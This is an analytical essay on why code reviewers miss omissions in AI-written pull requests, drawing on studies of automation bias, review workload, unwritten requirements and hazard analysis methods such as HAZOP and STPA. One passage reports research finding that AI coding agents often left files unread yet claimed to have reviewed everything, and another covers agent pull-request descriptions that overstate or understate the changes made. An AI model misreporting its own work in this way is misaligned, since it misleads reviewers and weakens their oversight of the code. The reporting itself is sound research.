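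The aid still improved performance overall. Its users gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the others. A team that judged it by the average would keep it, which would be sensible unless the events it failed to announce mattered most. A coding assistant at the clinic could similarly reduce mistakes across a year of pull requests while making the reviewer worse at catching the rare change that lacks an escalation path.

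The students relied on the aid too much even though they thought it less reliable than it was. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who missed more of the unannounced events also tended to agree that the aid made them more accurate and that it let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.44 for each).

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried remedies that a software team might also consider. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some learned about both kinds of error in training. The training cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. None of the remedies reduced missed-alert errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The "Verify" prompt appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not draw attention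 to an event the aid had missed. The second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, and a second code reviewer with her own work to finish might add as little.

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both errors in terms of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling, so they check the underlying information less often or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. On their account, the clinic's reviewer can make these errors even without a high opinion of the assistant, if she has other work to do and the pull request appears to be under control.

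The simulator differs from a pull request in two ways. First, its aid existed to raise alarms, so its silence meant that no action was needed. A coding assistant has no such role unless the team has also asked it to review the change. Second, the students could have seen every event they missed by looking at an instrument. In version A of the clinic change, the removed lines are like that instrument because they show the old rule about the doctor, and a less trusting reviewer would probably read them. In version B, nothing in the diff shows the rule, so even a fully alert reviewer would have to think of it herself. Automation bias is therefore a better explanation for approving version A than version B.

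### How trust could change the way a reviewer reads

Reviewers may read AI-written code less closely because it looks polished. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 from 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads that mention code review, and built a causal model of how coding agents change review. In this model, they propose that "surface plausibility", meaning that the code reads as clean and idiomatic, makes reviewers read less deeply and therefore catch fewer defects. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another wrote that people who see polished code "assume it's safe unless something obvious jumps out", and a missing step to page the doctor is not obvious.

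It is reasonable to notice polish in a colleague's work, because someone who took the time to choose good names and write helpful comments may well have also considered what happens if the nurse doesn't answer. An assistant produces good names and comments with almost no effort, so they are much weaker evidence that it considered that case. A reviewer who judges the assistant's code as she would a colleague's will give them too much weight.

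Agarwal and colleagues also propose that scepticism towards AI code makes people read it more closely, which counteracts its polish. One practitioner, who treats such code as the work of an overconfident junior developer, wrote, "I read every line like it's a puzzle." Close reading should help a reviewer catch a wrong line, but it helps with an omission only if it also prompts the reviewer to ask what is missing.

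All of this rests on opinion. Agarwal and colleagues treat their documents as practitioners' arguments rather than verified accounts of practice, and warn that AI may have written some of them. They acknowledge that such writing over-represents vocal early adopters and includes vendors' advocacy and hindsight after incidents. They call the result a proposed theory and did not test it. The documents are good evidence that many practitioners believe polished code gets a shallower review, but a developer who blames polish for a bug she missed may be wrong about the cause.

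The description can influence a reviewer before she has read any code. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews research on people who analyse data with an AI system's help. It reports that people who see the system's recommendation before forming their own view rely on it more, while those who form a hypothesis first use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. Code reviewers usually read the description first, which is the riskier order. If the clinic's reviewer had listed what a clinic needs from its message routing before she read the description, she might have included the doctor.

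Passing tests can falsely reassure a reviewer when the assistant wrote them too, because an assistant that overlooked the unanswered page in the code will probably overlook it again in the tests. Suppose one in five changes like this one lacks the escalation path, and an independent tester would think of the unanswered page half the time. If that tester's tests all pass, the chance that the path is missing falls from 20% to about 11%. If the assistant writes the tests and always repeats its oversight, passing tests leave the chance at 20%, so they give the reviewer no further evidence that the path exists.

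### What agents' descriptions leave out

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how well descriptions matched the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term is high if the description's length suits the amount of code that changed. The file-type term is high if the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed, and the task-type term is high if the description's wording fits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. A score below 0.61 counted as a high mismatch. Only 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, scored that low, though the rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. When Gong and colleagues compared the score with their own labels on 600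 pull requests, it caught 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms.

The low rate is reassuring about descriptions that plainly contradict the code, but the clinic's problem is different. In version B, the description would score close to 1 because it accurately describes a change that lacks the page to the doctor. In version A, the description might read "move paging to the new service" and omit the deleted rules. It could easily escape the count, because even with a zero for scope, full marks on the other two terms would give it 0.7, which is above the threshold.

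Gong and colleagues themselves read 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly mismatched the code. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. In 22.0%, it understated the scope by leaving out significant changes. Among refactorings, which resemble version A, understated scope was the most common problem, at 40.5%.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%. Some mismatches were probably also easy to spot, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and leftover template text. Still, the difference is evidence that reviewers do not approve whatever an agent describes confidently.

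A description may also give a false impression of how much the agent checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review, then compared the reports with logs of what each agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap in its report. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to disclose the gap.

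The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Suppose the clinic's assistant writes that it checked everything that depends on the old paging service, but it never opened the file with the ten-minute timer. A reviewer who believes the claim has no reason to open that file herself. If the assistant doesn't mention what it checked, she may assume it looked everywhere relevant, which can lead to a missed-alert error.

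Smyth and colleagues studied file reviews rather than pull-request descriptions. They used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding, and had a language model judge the reports. Their results, like the mismatch counts, concern what agents write. The results show that trusting these reports would often be a mistake, but not that reviewers actually trust them.

### The AI-label experiment

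The best test of how reviewers respond to AI authorship found no effect. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, which produced 1,788 reviews. Each piece of code appeared under the name of a fictional author, either a junior "Level 1 Engineer" or a "Principal Engineer", with a message saying either that AI had assisted with code generation or that no AI was used. The experimenters randomly matched authors and labels to code for each participant, so differences in the code could not explain differences in how reviewers responded to the labels.

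After each review, participants rated the code's quality, readability and security and the author's ability. The AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. On a standardised scale of the author's competence, it changed the rating by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). Over-trust should raise ratings, but the upper end of this interval is consistent with at most a very small rise.

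The author's title affected how participants judged identical code. They rated the senior author 0.178 higher on competence and the senior author's code 0.148 higher on effectiveness, and they also judged that code more secure. Professional reviewers can therefore be influenced by what they know about an author, but the use of AI did not influence them in this experiment.

Earlier studies summarised by Butler and colleagues found bias against AI use. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated colleagues who used AI as 9% less competent. This effect came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than patches labelled as human-written. These findings do not suggest that reviewers become lenient simply because they are told AI was used.

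However, the Microsoft experiment measured opinions, whereas the missed-alert error is a failure to detect something. Three of the four pieces of code had planted bugs, eight in all, but Butler and colleagues did not report who found them. The students in the flight simulator underrated their aid and still missed events that it did not announce. Reviewers could likewise rate AI-labelled code the same as other code while checking it less thoroughly. The number of comments, the experiment's closest measure of behaviour, did not change with the AI label either, but a comment about a variable name counted as much as one about a serious bug. Butler and colleagues also began requiring at least one comment partway through, because some participants had left none even on code with planted bugs.

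The label was also mild. It described AI as a human author's tool, whereas the clinic's assistant wrote and submitted the whole change. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant noticed the label. Some clearly did, since 28 of 238 written responses to AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 for the other code.

Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues think this familiarity explains why they found no penalty for AI use, and they limit their conclusion to similar workplaces. The familiarity also makes the result harder to interpret as evidence against over-trust. People used to polished AI code may now read all polished code too quickly, and an experiment that compares labels would not reveal a habit that affects code under both labels equally.

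More importantly, the AI label indicated only that AI had been used, not how good the AI was. The "Principal Engineer" label, which implies a record of competence, did raise ratings. A reviewer who thinks her assistant is as good as a principal engineer might show a similar bias, but the experiment did not test this.

### Experts, realistic tasks and the effort of objecting

Studies of other AI-assisted decisions also disagree about automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche count nine that found it and four that did not, though the counts are approximate because one study appears twice among the nine and their breakdown of those studies adds up to ten. They attribute the disagreement mainly to who took part. Five of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Two used experts on tasks unlike their real work. The evidence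 was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

This is a good reason to doubt that results from students in a flight simulator apply as strongly to professionals reviewing code they will have to maintain. But Ziadeh and Knoche describe automation bias as trusting an AI system's recommendations over one's own judgment, which corresponds to following wrong advice. Experts may be good at rejecting recommendations they can see are wrong and still fail to notice something nobody has mentioned. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that in tasks involving text or images, mental fatigue can lead people to look only at what the AI system has highlighted. Code review is tiring work with text, and an assistant's description highlights only some parts of a change.

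Trends on GitHub don't clearly show reviewers becoming complacent either. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human pull requests. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true, since a team can review more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. That developer chose to use the assistant and may be the person most inclined to trust it. However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their findings reverse depending on whether that developer counts as an independent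 reviewer.

People may also accept an AI system's mistakes because objecting takes work. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. At the clinic, approval takes one click. To object to the missing escalation path, the reviewer has to open the paging service, confirm that nothing there calls the doctor, perhaps ask a nurse what should happen, and explain all this in a comment. She might suspect a problem and approve anyway. From outside this looks like over-trust, but a warning about trust would do little. Making it easier to raise the question might help.

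### What the view predicts

If over-trust is the cause, reviewers should miss the same omission more often when they believe that a capable assistant wrote the change. Telling reviewers only whether a colleague or an assistant wrote the clinic change would not fully test this, so some should also hear that the assistant has a poor record and others that it has an excellent one. The last group should catch the omission least often. The effect should also be larger for version A than for version B, because only version A contains deleted rules that a more careful reader could find.

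The experiment should include a change with a visible mistake, such as one that pages the nurse about routine messages. A reviewer who trusts the assistant too much should also miss more of these mistakes, because she reads everything less carefully. If the label doesn't affect how often reviewers miss either kind of defect, but they still miss far more omissions than visible mistakes, the better explanation is that missing code is hard to see.

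Some of the changes should also be complete, to measure over-rejection, the share of acceptable changes that reviewers reject. Suppose reviewers who are told that the assistant has a poor record catch 45% of the defective changes instead of 30%, but also reject 25% of the good ones instead of 10%. They may have become stricter without getting better at finding what is missing.

Butler and colleagues may already have the data for a first look at whether reviewers detected fewer bugs under the AI label, even though their ratings stayed the same. They know where the planted bugs are and recorded reviewers' comments on individual lines, so they could check which comments identified a bug.

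## The view that there is too much generated code to read

On this view, a reviewer who could think of the supervising doctor, and who doesn't especially trust the assistant, may still approve the clinic change without noticing the omission because she has a dozen other pull requests to review. AI assistants have greatly increased the amount of code that teams submit, and the number of reviewers has not kept pace.

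### Why haste would hide omissions first

This view can explain why reviewers miss omissions more than other defects only if haste affects some parts of a review more than others. A reviewer can hardly claim to have reviewed a change without looking at the lines in the diff, but nobody can tell whether she also asked what happens when the nurse doesn't answer, or checked whether the paging service repeats unanswered pages. These checks also turn up nothing on most changes, so a reviewer who has to save ten minutes will probably skip them.

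Reading the changes could quickly use up the time for this search. In a survey of developers at a large software company, the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). Suppose the clinic's reviewer has 8 hours a week and receives 20 changes averaging 100 lines each. At 300 lines an hour, the middle of the 200 to 400 that an older guideline for code inspections recommends, reading them would take her about 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving 80 minutes for the search.

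She then has 24 minutes for each change (480 ÷ 20). Reading takes 20 of them, which leaves 4 minutes to think about what the code lacks. If the team's output doubles to 40 changes, she has 12 minutes for each and must read 500 lines an hour just to see every line. That is faster than the guideline allows, and it leaves her no time to think about what is missing.

The result depends on her reading speed. At 400 lines an hour, she has 9 spare minutes per change before the increase and is 3 minutes short after it. At 200 lines an hour, she is already 6 minutes short per change when there are 20 changes.

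This view depends even more on the size of the changes. The clinic change is five lines long and takes the reviewer one minute to read. If every change were that short, she could read all 40 in 40 minutes and have more than seven hours left to ask about nurses and doctors. Lack of time can explain this approval only if larger changes in her queue are using up the day.

### How fast the queue has grown

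The most detailed measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month.

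| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

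The clinic reviewer's load looks lighter when calculated with the median sizes in the table. Twenty changes of 35 lines would take her 2.3 hours at 300 lines an hour, well within her eight hours. Forty changes of 61 lines would take 8.1 hours, so she could read nearly all of them but do nothing else. But the median doesn't reflect the few very large changes that take up much of a reviewer's time, so the true load is probably heavier.

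He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with many new codebases and no limits on tool budgets. They treat their estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

Meta has had a comparable increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, lines per human-submitted change grew by 105.9% and changes per developer per month by 51%. If both averages apply to the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code (2.059 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The authors all work at Meta and use these figures to argue for a system they built to approve low-risk changes automatically, so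 they have some interest in showing that human review is a bottleneck.

Increases across the industry seem to be smaller. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Their data came from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. After a company adopted coding agents, its lines of code rose by 30% and its pull requests by 23%. Even a 23% rise would cut the clinic reviewer's time per change from 24 minutes to 19.5, eliminating the four minutes she had for thinking about missing behaviour.

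### What happened to review

At He and colleagues' company, reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests, though they did not write less in total. Before the target, about 39% of pull requests had a written human comment. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and only about 21% had one, so the number without a comment had roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

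This is what we would expect if each reviewer has a fixed amount of attention. It doesn't prove that reviewers missed anything, because a reviewer may check the paging service, find that it already calls the doctor, and rightly approve the change without comment. But it seems unlikely that reviewers doubled the number of these careful, silent approvals while their workload was also doubling.

Companies in Chen and Stratton's study seem to have responded differently. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and that the number of comments on each one rose by 35%. According to Infobae, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, and the share of employees who review code grew by 14%. Reviewers at these companies did not obviously become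 more lenient, which counts against the idea that more code always means shallower review.

AI agents may account for part of the rise in comments, though. They wrote 23% of the review comments in the study. If the 35% increase includes those comments, human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.77 = 1.04).

Open-source projects provide a much larger sample, but one that is harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had received no review from a person or another AI system.

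Much of that figure reflects which projects the agents' pull requests went to, so it supports the view less strongly than it seems to. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. Counting only reviews in which a person took part, the rates were almost the same, at 30% for agents' pull requests and 31% for people's.

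On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. Directing an agent leaves a reviewer less time to ask what the code should do, although a good instruction could also supply missing escalation logic, such as "page the doctor if nobody answers".

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a pattern similar to the one at He and colleagues' company. It tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell for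 both kinds, and the rate for code without AI traces fell until it matched the rate for AI code.

Workload explains a decline across all code more easily than trust in the assistant does. If reviewers were simply relying on the assistant's competence, they should have kept checking colleagues' code as carefully as before. Data from He and colleagues also fit the workload explanation better. After allowing for size, AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same developer in the same month, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them. The comparison is imperfect because the company decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and by the end about 90% had the label.

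### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of others at the same company in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there. The survey received 2,590 usable responses, a response rate of 9%, but many questions went to only some respondents. Between 242 and 322 people, all with experience from before AI-assisted coding, answered each of the comparisons below.

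| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

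Respondents also found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews (56% said harder, 22% easier), and 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before. The third row of the table comes closest to supporting the view directly, because respondents admit to cutting reviews short, but we can't tell from it what they cut. Descriptions had improved, however, which should save reviewers some time.

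Some of the pressure came from colleagues rather than the length of the queue. One interviewee said of pull request authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it. Seeing that danger required knowledge of the whole product, which a reviewer in a hurry has little chance to apply.

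The survey's best-known finding counts against the claim that the first thing hurried reviewers stop doing is looking for missing behaviour. Of 322 respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and only 14% disagreed. 56% said they put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem. Interviewees explained that AI tools now catch many small faults, freeing reviewers to think about the larger picture, and that the volume of code forces them to choose what to check. If so, reviewers may be giving up line-by-line reading while still asking about a change's purpose.

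Even so, a reviewer who asks about purpose can miss that the clinic change never escalates to a doctor. The change addresses the right problem, and its design is sensible and its intent clear. She would also have to ask whether the design covers a nurse who doesn't answer. The survey did not cover that kind of completeness, but 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss design with reviewers in advance less often, while 20% disagreed. The diff may therefore be the first chance for anyone but the author to raise the question.

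Using AI to review code did not seem to relieve the load. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much respondents used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16), probably because long queues drive people to try it. Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But 54% said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had left their own review insufficient.

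Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen in use. The most popular were having authors review their own changes before submitting them (27%), telling reviewers more about the intent behind a change (26%), and documenting unwritten knowledge of the codebase (19%). Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review.

The ranking is affected by how widespread each remedy was, because respondents could choose only remedies they had experienced. About 31% had experience of extra people or hours, and roughly a third of them chose that remedy. About 36% had experience of authors explaining their intent, and nearly three-quarters of them chose it. Oversized pull requests had been blocked in the experience of 18% of respondents, and 11% of all respondents chose that remedy, or about three-fifths of those who had seen it.

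Lack of time doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because reviewers seem to value information about what the code is for at least as much as extra hours. The clinic's reviewer also lacks this information. But in answers to a separate question about how reviewers managed their own attention, allowing more time for review tied for first with being selective about what to look at. Newman and colleagues stress that these are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether any of the remedies led reviewers to find more defects.

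### Rare faults and long queues

Most pull requests need no escalation path, so a reviewer who reads forty a week may go months without seeing one that lacks a path it needs. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, often before they have looked long enough to find what is there.

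This effect has not been tested in code review, and there are reasons to doubt that it applies there. The experiment's tools appeared in the pictures, but a reviewer has to notice that the code to page the doctor is absent from the diff. Participants also made hundreds of quick decisions about unrelated pictures, while a reviewer knows her system and can ask the author about the code.

More code does not by itself make omissions a smaller share of changes, either. If two changes in a hundred lack an escalation path, doubling the output leaves the share at two in a hundred. The effect might explain why reviewers miss such changes at all, but it can explain why they miss more of them as output grows only if the share falls. That could happen where AI tools remove the obvious faults before a person sees the code. The reviewer would then find fewer problems of any kind and might learn to expect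 none.

### Flat revert rates

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly as human review decreased. That share should have risen if reviewers were letting through many more defects. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which at least doesn't suggest that reviewers had started to accept everything.

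Companies that sell measurement tools have published conflicting claims about code quality. Jellyfish, summarising an early version of Chen and Stratton's research, wrote that quality did not seem to suffer. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reported declining quality and accelerating incidents. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, so He and colleagues' figures deserve more weight. Those figures are evidence against a sudden general fall in quality.

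These measures are much weaker evidence about missing escalation paths. Suppose the clinic receives two urgent messages a week and the nurse fails to acknowledge one page in a hundred. Four urgent messages arrive in the two weeks after the merge, with about a 4% chance that any goes unanswered. On average, nearly a year will pass before the missing ten-minute timer matters. When it does, the team will probably add the timer in a new pull request instead of reverting the whole message service, so the revert rate still won't change. The measures cover a short period and miss defects and incidents, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

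### Smaller changes and more time

If reviewers miss the omission because they lack time, they should catch it more often when they have less code to read or more time to read it. A team could test this by putting the clinic's five lines in a 40-line pull request for some reviewers and a 400-line one for others, and giving half of each group ten minutes and the other half thirty. Reviewers with the short pull request and the longer limit should catch the omission most often. Adding a second defect, a line that pages the nurse about routine messages, would show whether haste affects omissions more than wrong lines. If it does, the extra time should raise the catch rate more for the missing page than for the wrong line.

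In Braz and colleagues' holiday-system experiment, reviewers had no queue of other changes waiting, and many read closely enough to catch the unrelated bug. Most still overlooked the missing check, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason.

Smaller pull requests could even make some omissions harder to find. If the assistant submits the classifier, the queue and the paging as three separate changes, each is short and complete on its own. The reviewer of the third may assume that the page to the doctor will come in a fourth. Teams that split their changes would need someone to review the combined result.

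Extra time should also help more with version A, where the reviewer can use it to trace the removed rules. In version B, spending half an hour rereading five correct lines would help her less than asking a nurse what the clinic does about unanswered pages. But she would only ask if it occurred to her that there might be a rule.

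## The view that the rule was never written down, and hazard analysis as the remedy

The clinic's reviewer can compare the diff with its description, its tests, the rest of the codebase and whatever she happens to know. If the rule about the supervising doctor exists only in the on-call nurse's head, she can't learn it from any of these. Safety engineers would therefore look for the cause of the approval outside the review. Even with more time and less trust in the assistant, the reviewer would still be reading five correct lines, with no statement of what the software must do when a page goes unanswered.

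The ten-minute rule is then an unstated rule, a requirement that people in an organisation rely on but that no ticket, specification or test contains. In Version A, a rule can become unstated if the old program was its only written record, because merging the rewrite removes both the record and the behaviour. The deleted lines remain in the codebase's history, but a later reviewer has no reason to look there.

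The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an example from the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A reviewer who compared the code only with those requirements could well have found nothing wrong.

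### Missing requirements on two spacecraft

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined the origins of 209 software errors, 87 from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. The errors were found during integration and system testing and could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had put it there, and what weakness in the process had made that mistake likely. A 2017 blog post summarises her results.

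Omitted operations were one of her four categories, and many were missing checks on whether input data were reasonable. Behaviour that was present but wrong made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors. Omissions therefore can't have been the largest group on Voyager, although they were in Glass's aircraft software.

Most of the omitted operations happened because someone failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Lutz traced the causes a stage further back and found that missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. Errors unrelated to safety more often came from the design phase. Rules that protect people from harm therefore seem especially likely to go unwritten, although nearly half of one group of errors is much less than half of all errors.

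Lutz also found that faults where the software met other parts of the system came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them. The clinic's rule depends on similar communication, because the nurses who know it must explain it to the developers who write the code.

Glass, by contrast, had attributed few of the errors he studied to inadequate requirements. The disagreement may come partly from method, since he sorted errors from written reports, while Lutz traced each fault back through the mistakes that led to it. Their samples also differed: his errors had reached operation, while hers surfaced in testing. Neither studied code review or AI-generated code.

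The holiday-system experiment is clearer evidence that unstated rules don't explain every omission reviewers miss. Reviewers don't need a specification to know that an employee can't buy minus five days of holiday, but 45 of 66 never found the missing check. A missing rule is a better explanation for version B than for version A, where the rule appears in the deleted lines, so giving reviewers the doctor rule in writing should raise the catch rate much more for version B.

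### Guide words and HAZOP

Hazard analysis can produce the missing written rule before or during review by working back from possible harms. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an urgent message that nobody has read.

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), one of the older methods, for chemical plants. Leveson and Thomas note that it starts from a deviation from what the designers intended rather than from the failure of a part. This suits software, which can do the wrong thing without any part failing.

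The team takes a drawing of the plant, chooses one section of pipe and states what should happen there, for example that coolant flows to a reactor at a certain rate. It then applies a fixed set of guide words to the flow to identify ways it could go wrong. "No" means no flow, "less" means too little, and "reverse" means coolant running backwards. For each deviation that could occur, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the plant needs more. Then it moves to the next section of pipe.

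At the clinic, the flows carry information instead of coolant. A message goes to the classifier, a label goes to the queue, a page goes to the nurse, and an acknowledgement comes back. The seven basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and many teams add "early" and "late". Four flows and nine words make 36 combinations. The team can immediately drop some that are meaningless, such as a reverse label. "No label" leads the team to consider the classifier being down, "no acknowledgement" an unanswered page, and "more messages" a night when six urgent ones arrive together.

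A reviewer can finish a list of 36 prompts, unlike an open-ended search for problems. But the team must draw the flows from the clinic's work, not from the diff. The assistant's five lines contain no acknowledgement, so a drawing based on them would have only three flows, and nobody would combine "no" with the missing fourth flow, the acknowledgement.

### STPA on the clinic's message routing

Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a newer method, for complex systems that rely heavily on software. It covers accidents in which every part works as designed. In the clinic example, even if the classifier labels the message correctly, the paging service sends the page and the pager rings, the patient can still come to harm because the pager is on a desk. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps.

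In the first step, the team names losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that the people involved value. The clinic might list harm to a patient (L-1) and staff time taken from other patients (L-2). A hazard is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Here there are two:

- H-1: An urgent message stays unread by anyone who can act on it (leads to L-1).
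- H-2: Staff receive pages that they don't need (leads to L-2).

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes as hazards. "The classifier is down" is a cause, and a team that listed it as a hazard might buy a more reliable classifier and never think about the pager. After listing the hazards, the team inverts each one to get a constraint, so H-1 becomes "someone who can act must read every urgent message in time". A second kind of constraint covers what happens if prevention fails. If an urgent message stays unread, the software must detect this and bring the message to somebody else. This constraint is almost the escalation path, and the team can derive it without having heard of the ten-minute rule.

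In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. Each controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions downwards and receives feedback from below. Leveson and Thomas advise checking that every controller receives the feedback its responsibilities require. The clinic's software labels messages and pages staff, and it needs an acknowledgement in return. The five-line program is responsible for getting urgent messages to a nurse but receives nothing back from her, so a team could find the gap from the diagram alone. Leveson and Thomas also describe a common flaw in which the control logic treats earlier actions as successful, particularly when there is no feedback.

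In the third step, the team asks of each control action whether a hazard could follow in any of four cases:

- Nobody gives the action.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm, or gives it wrongly.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Each answer must state the circumstances. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brake. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off, so "the brake is applied" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

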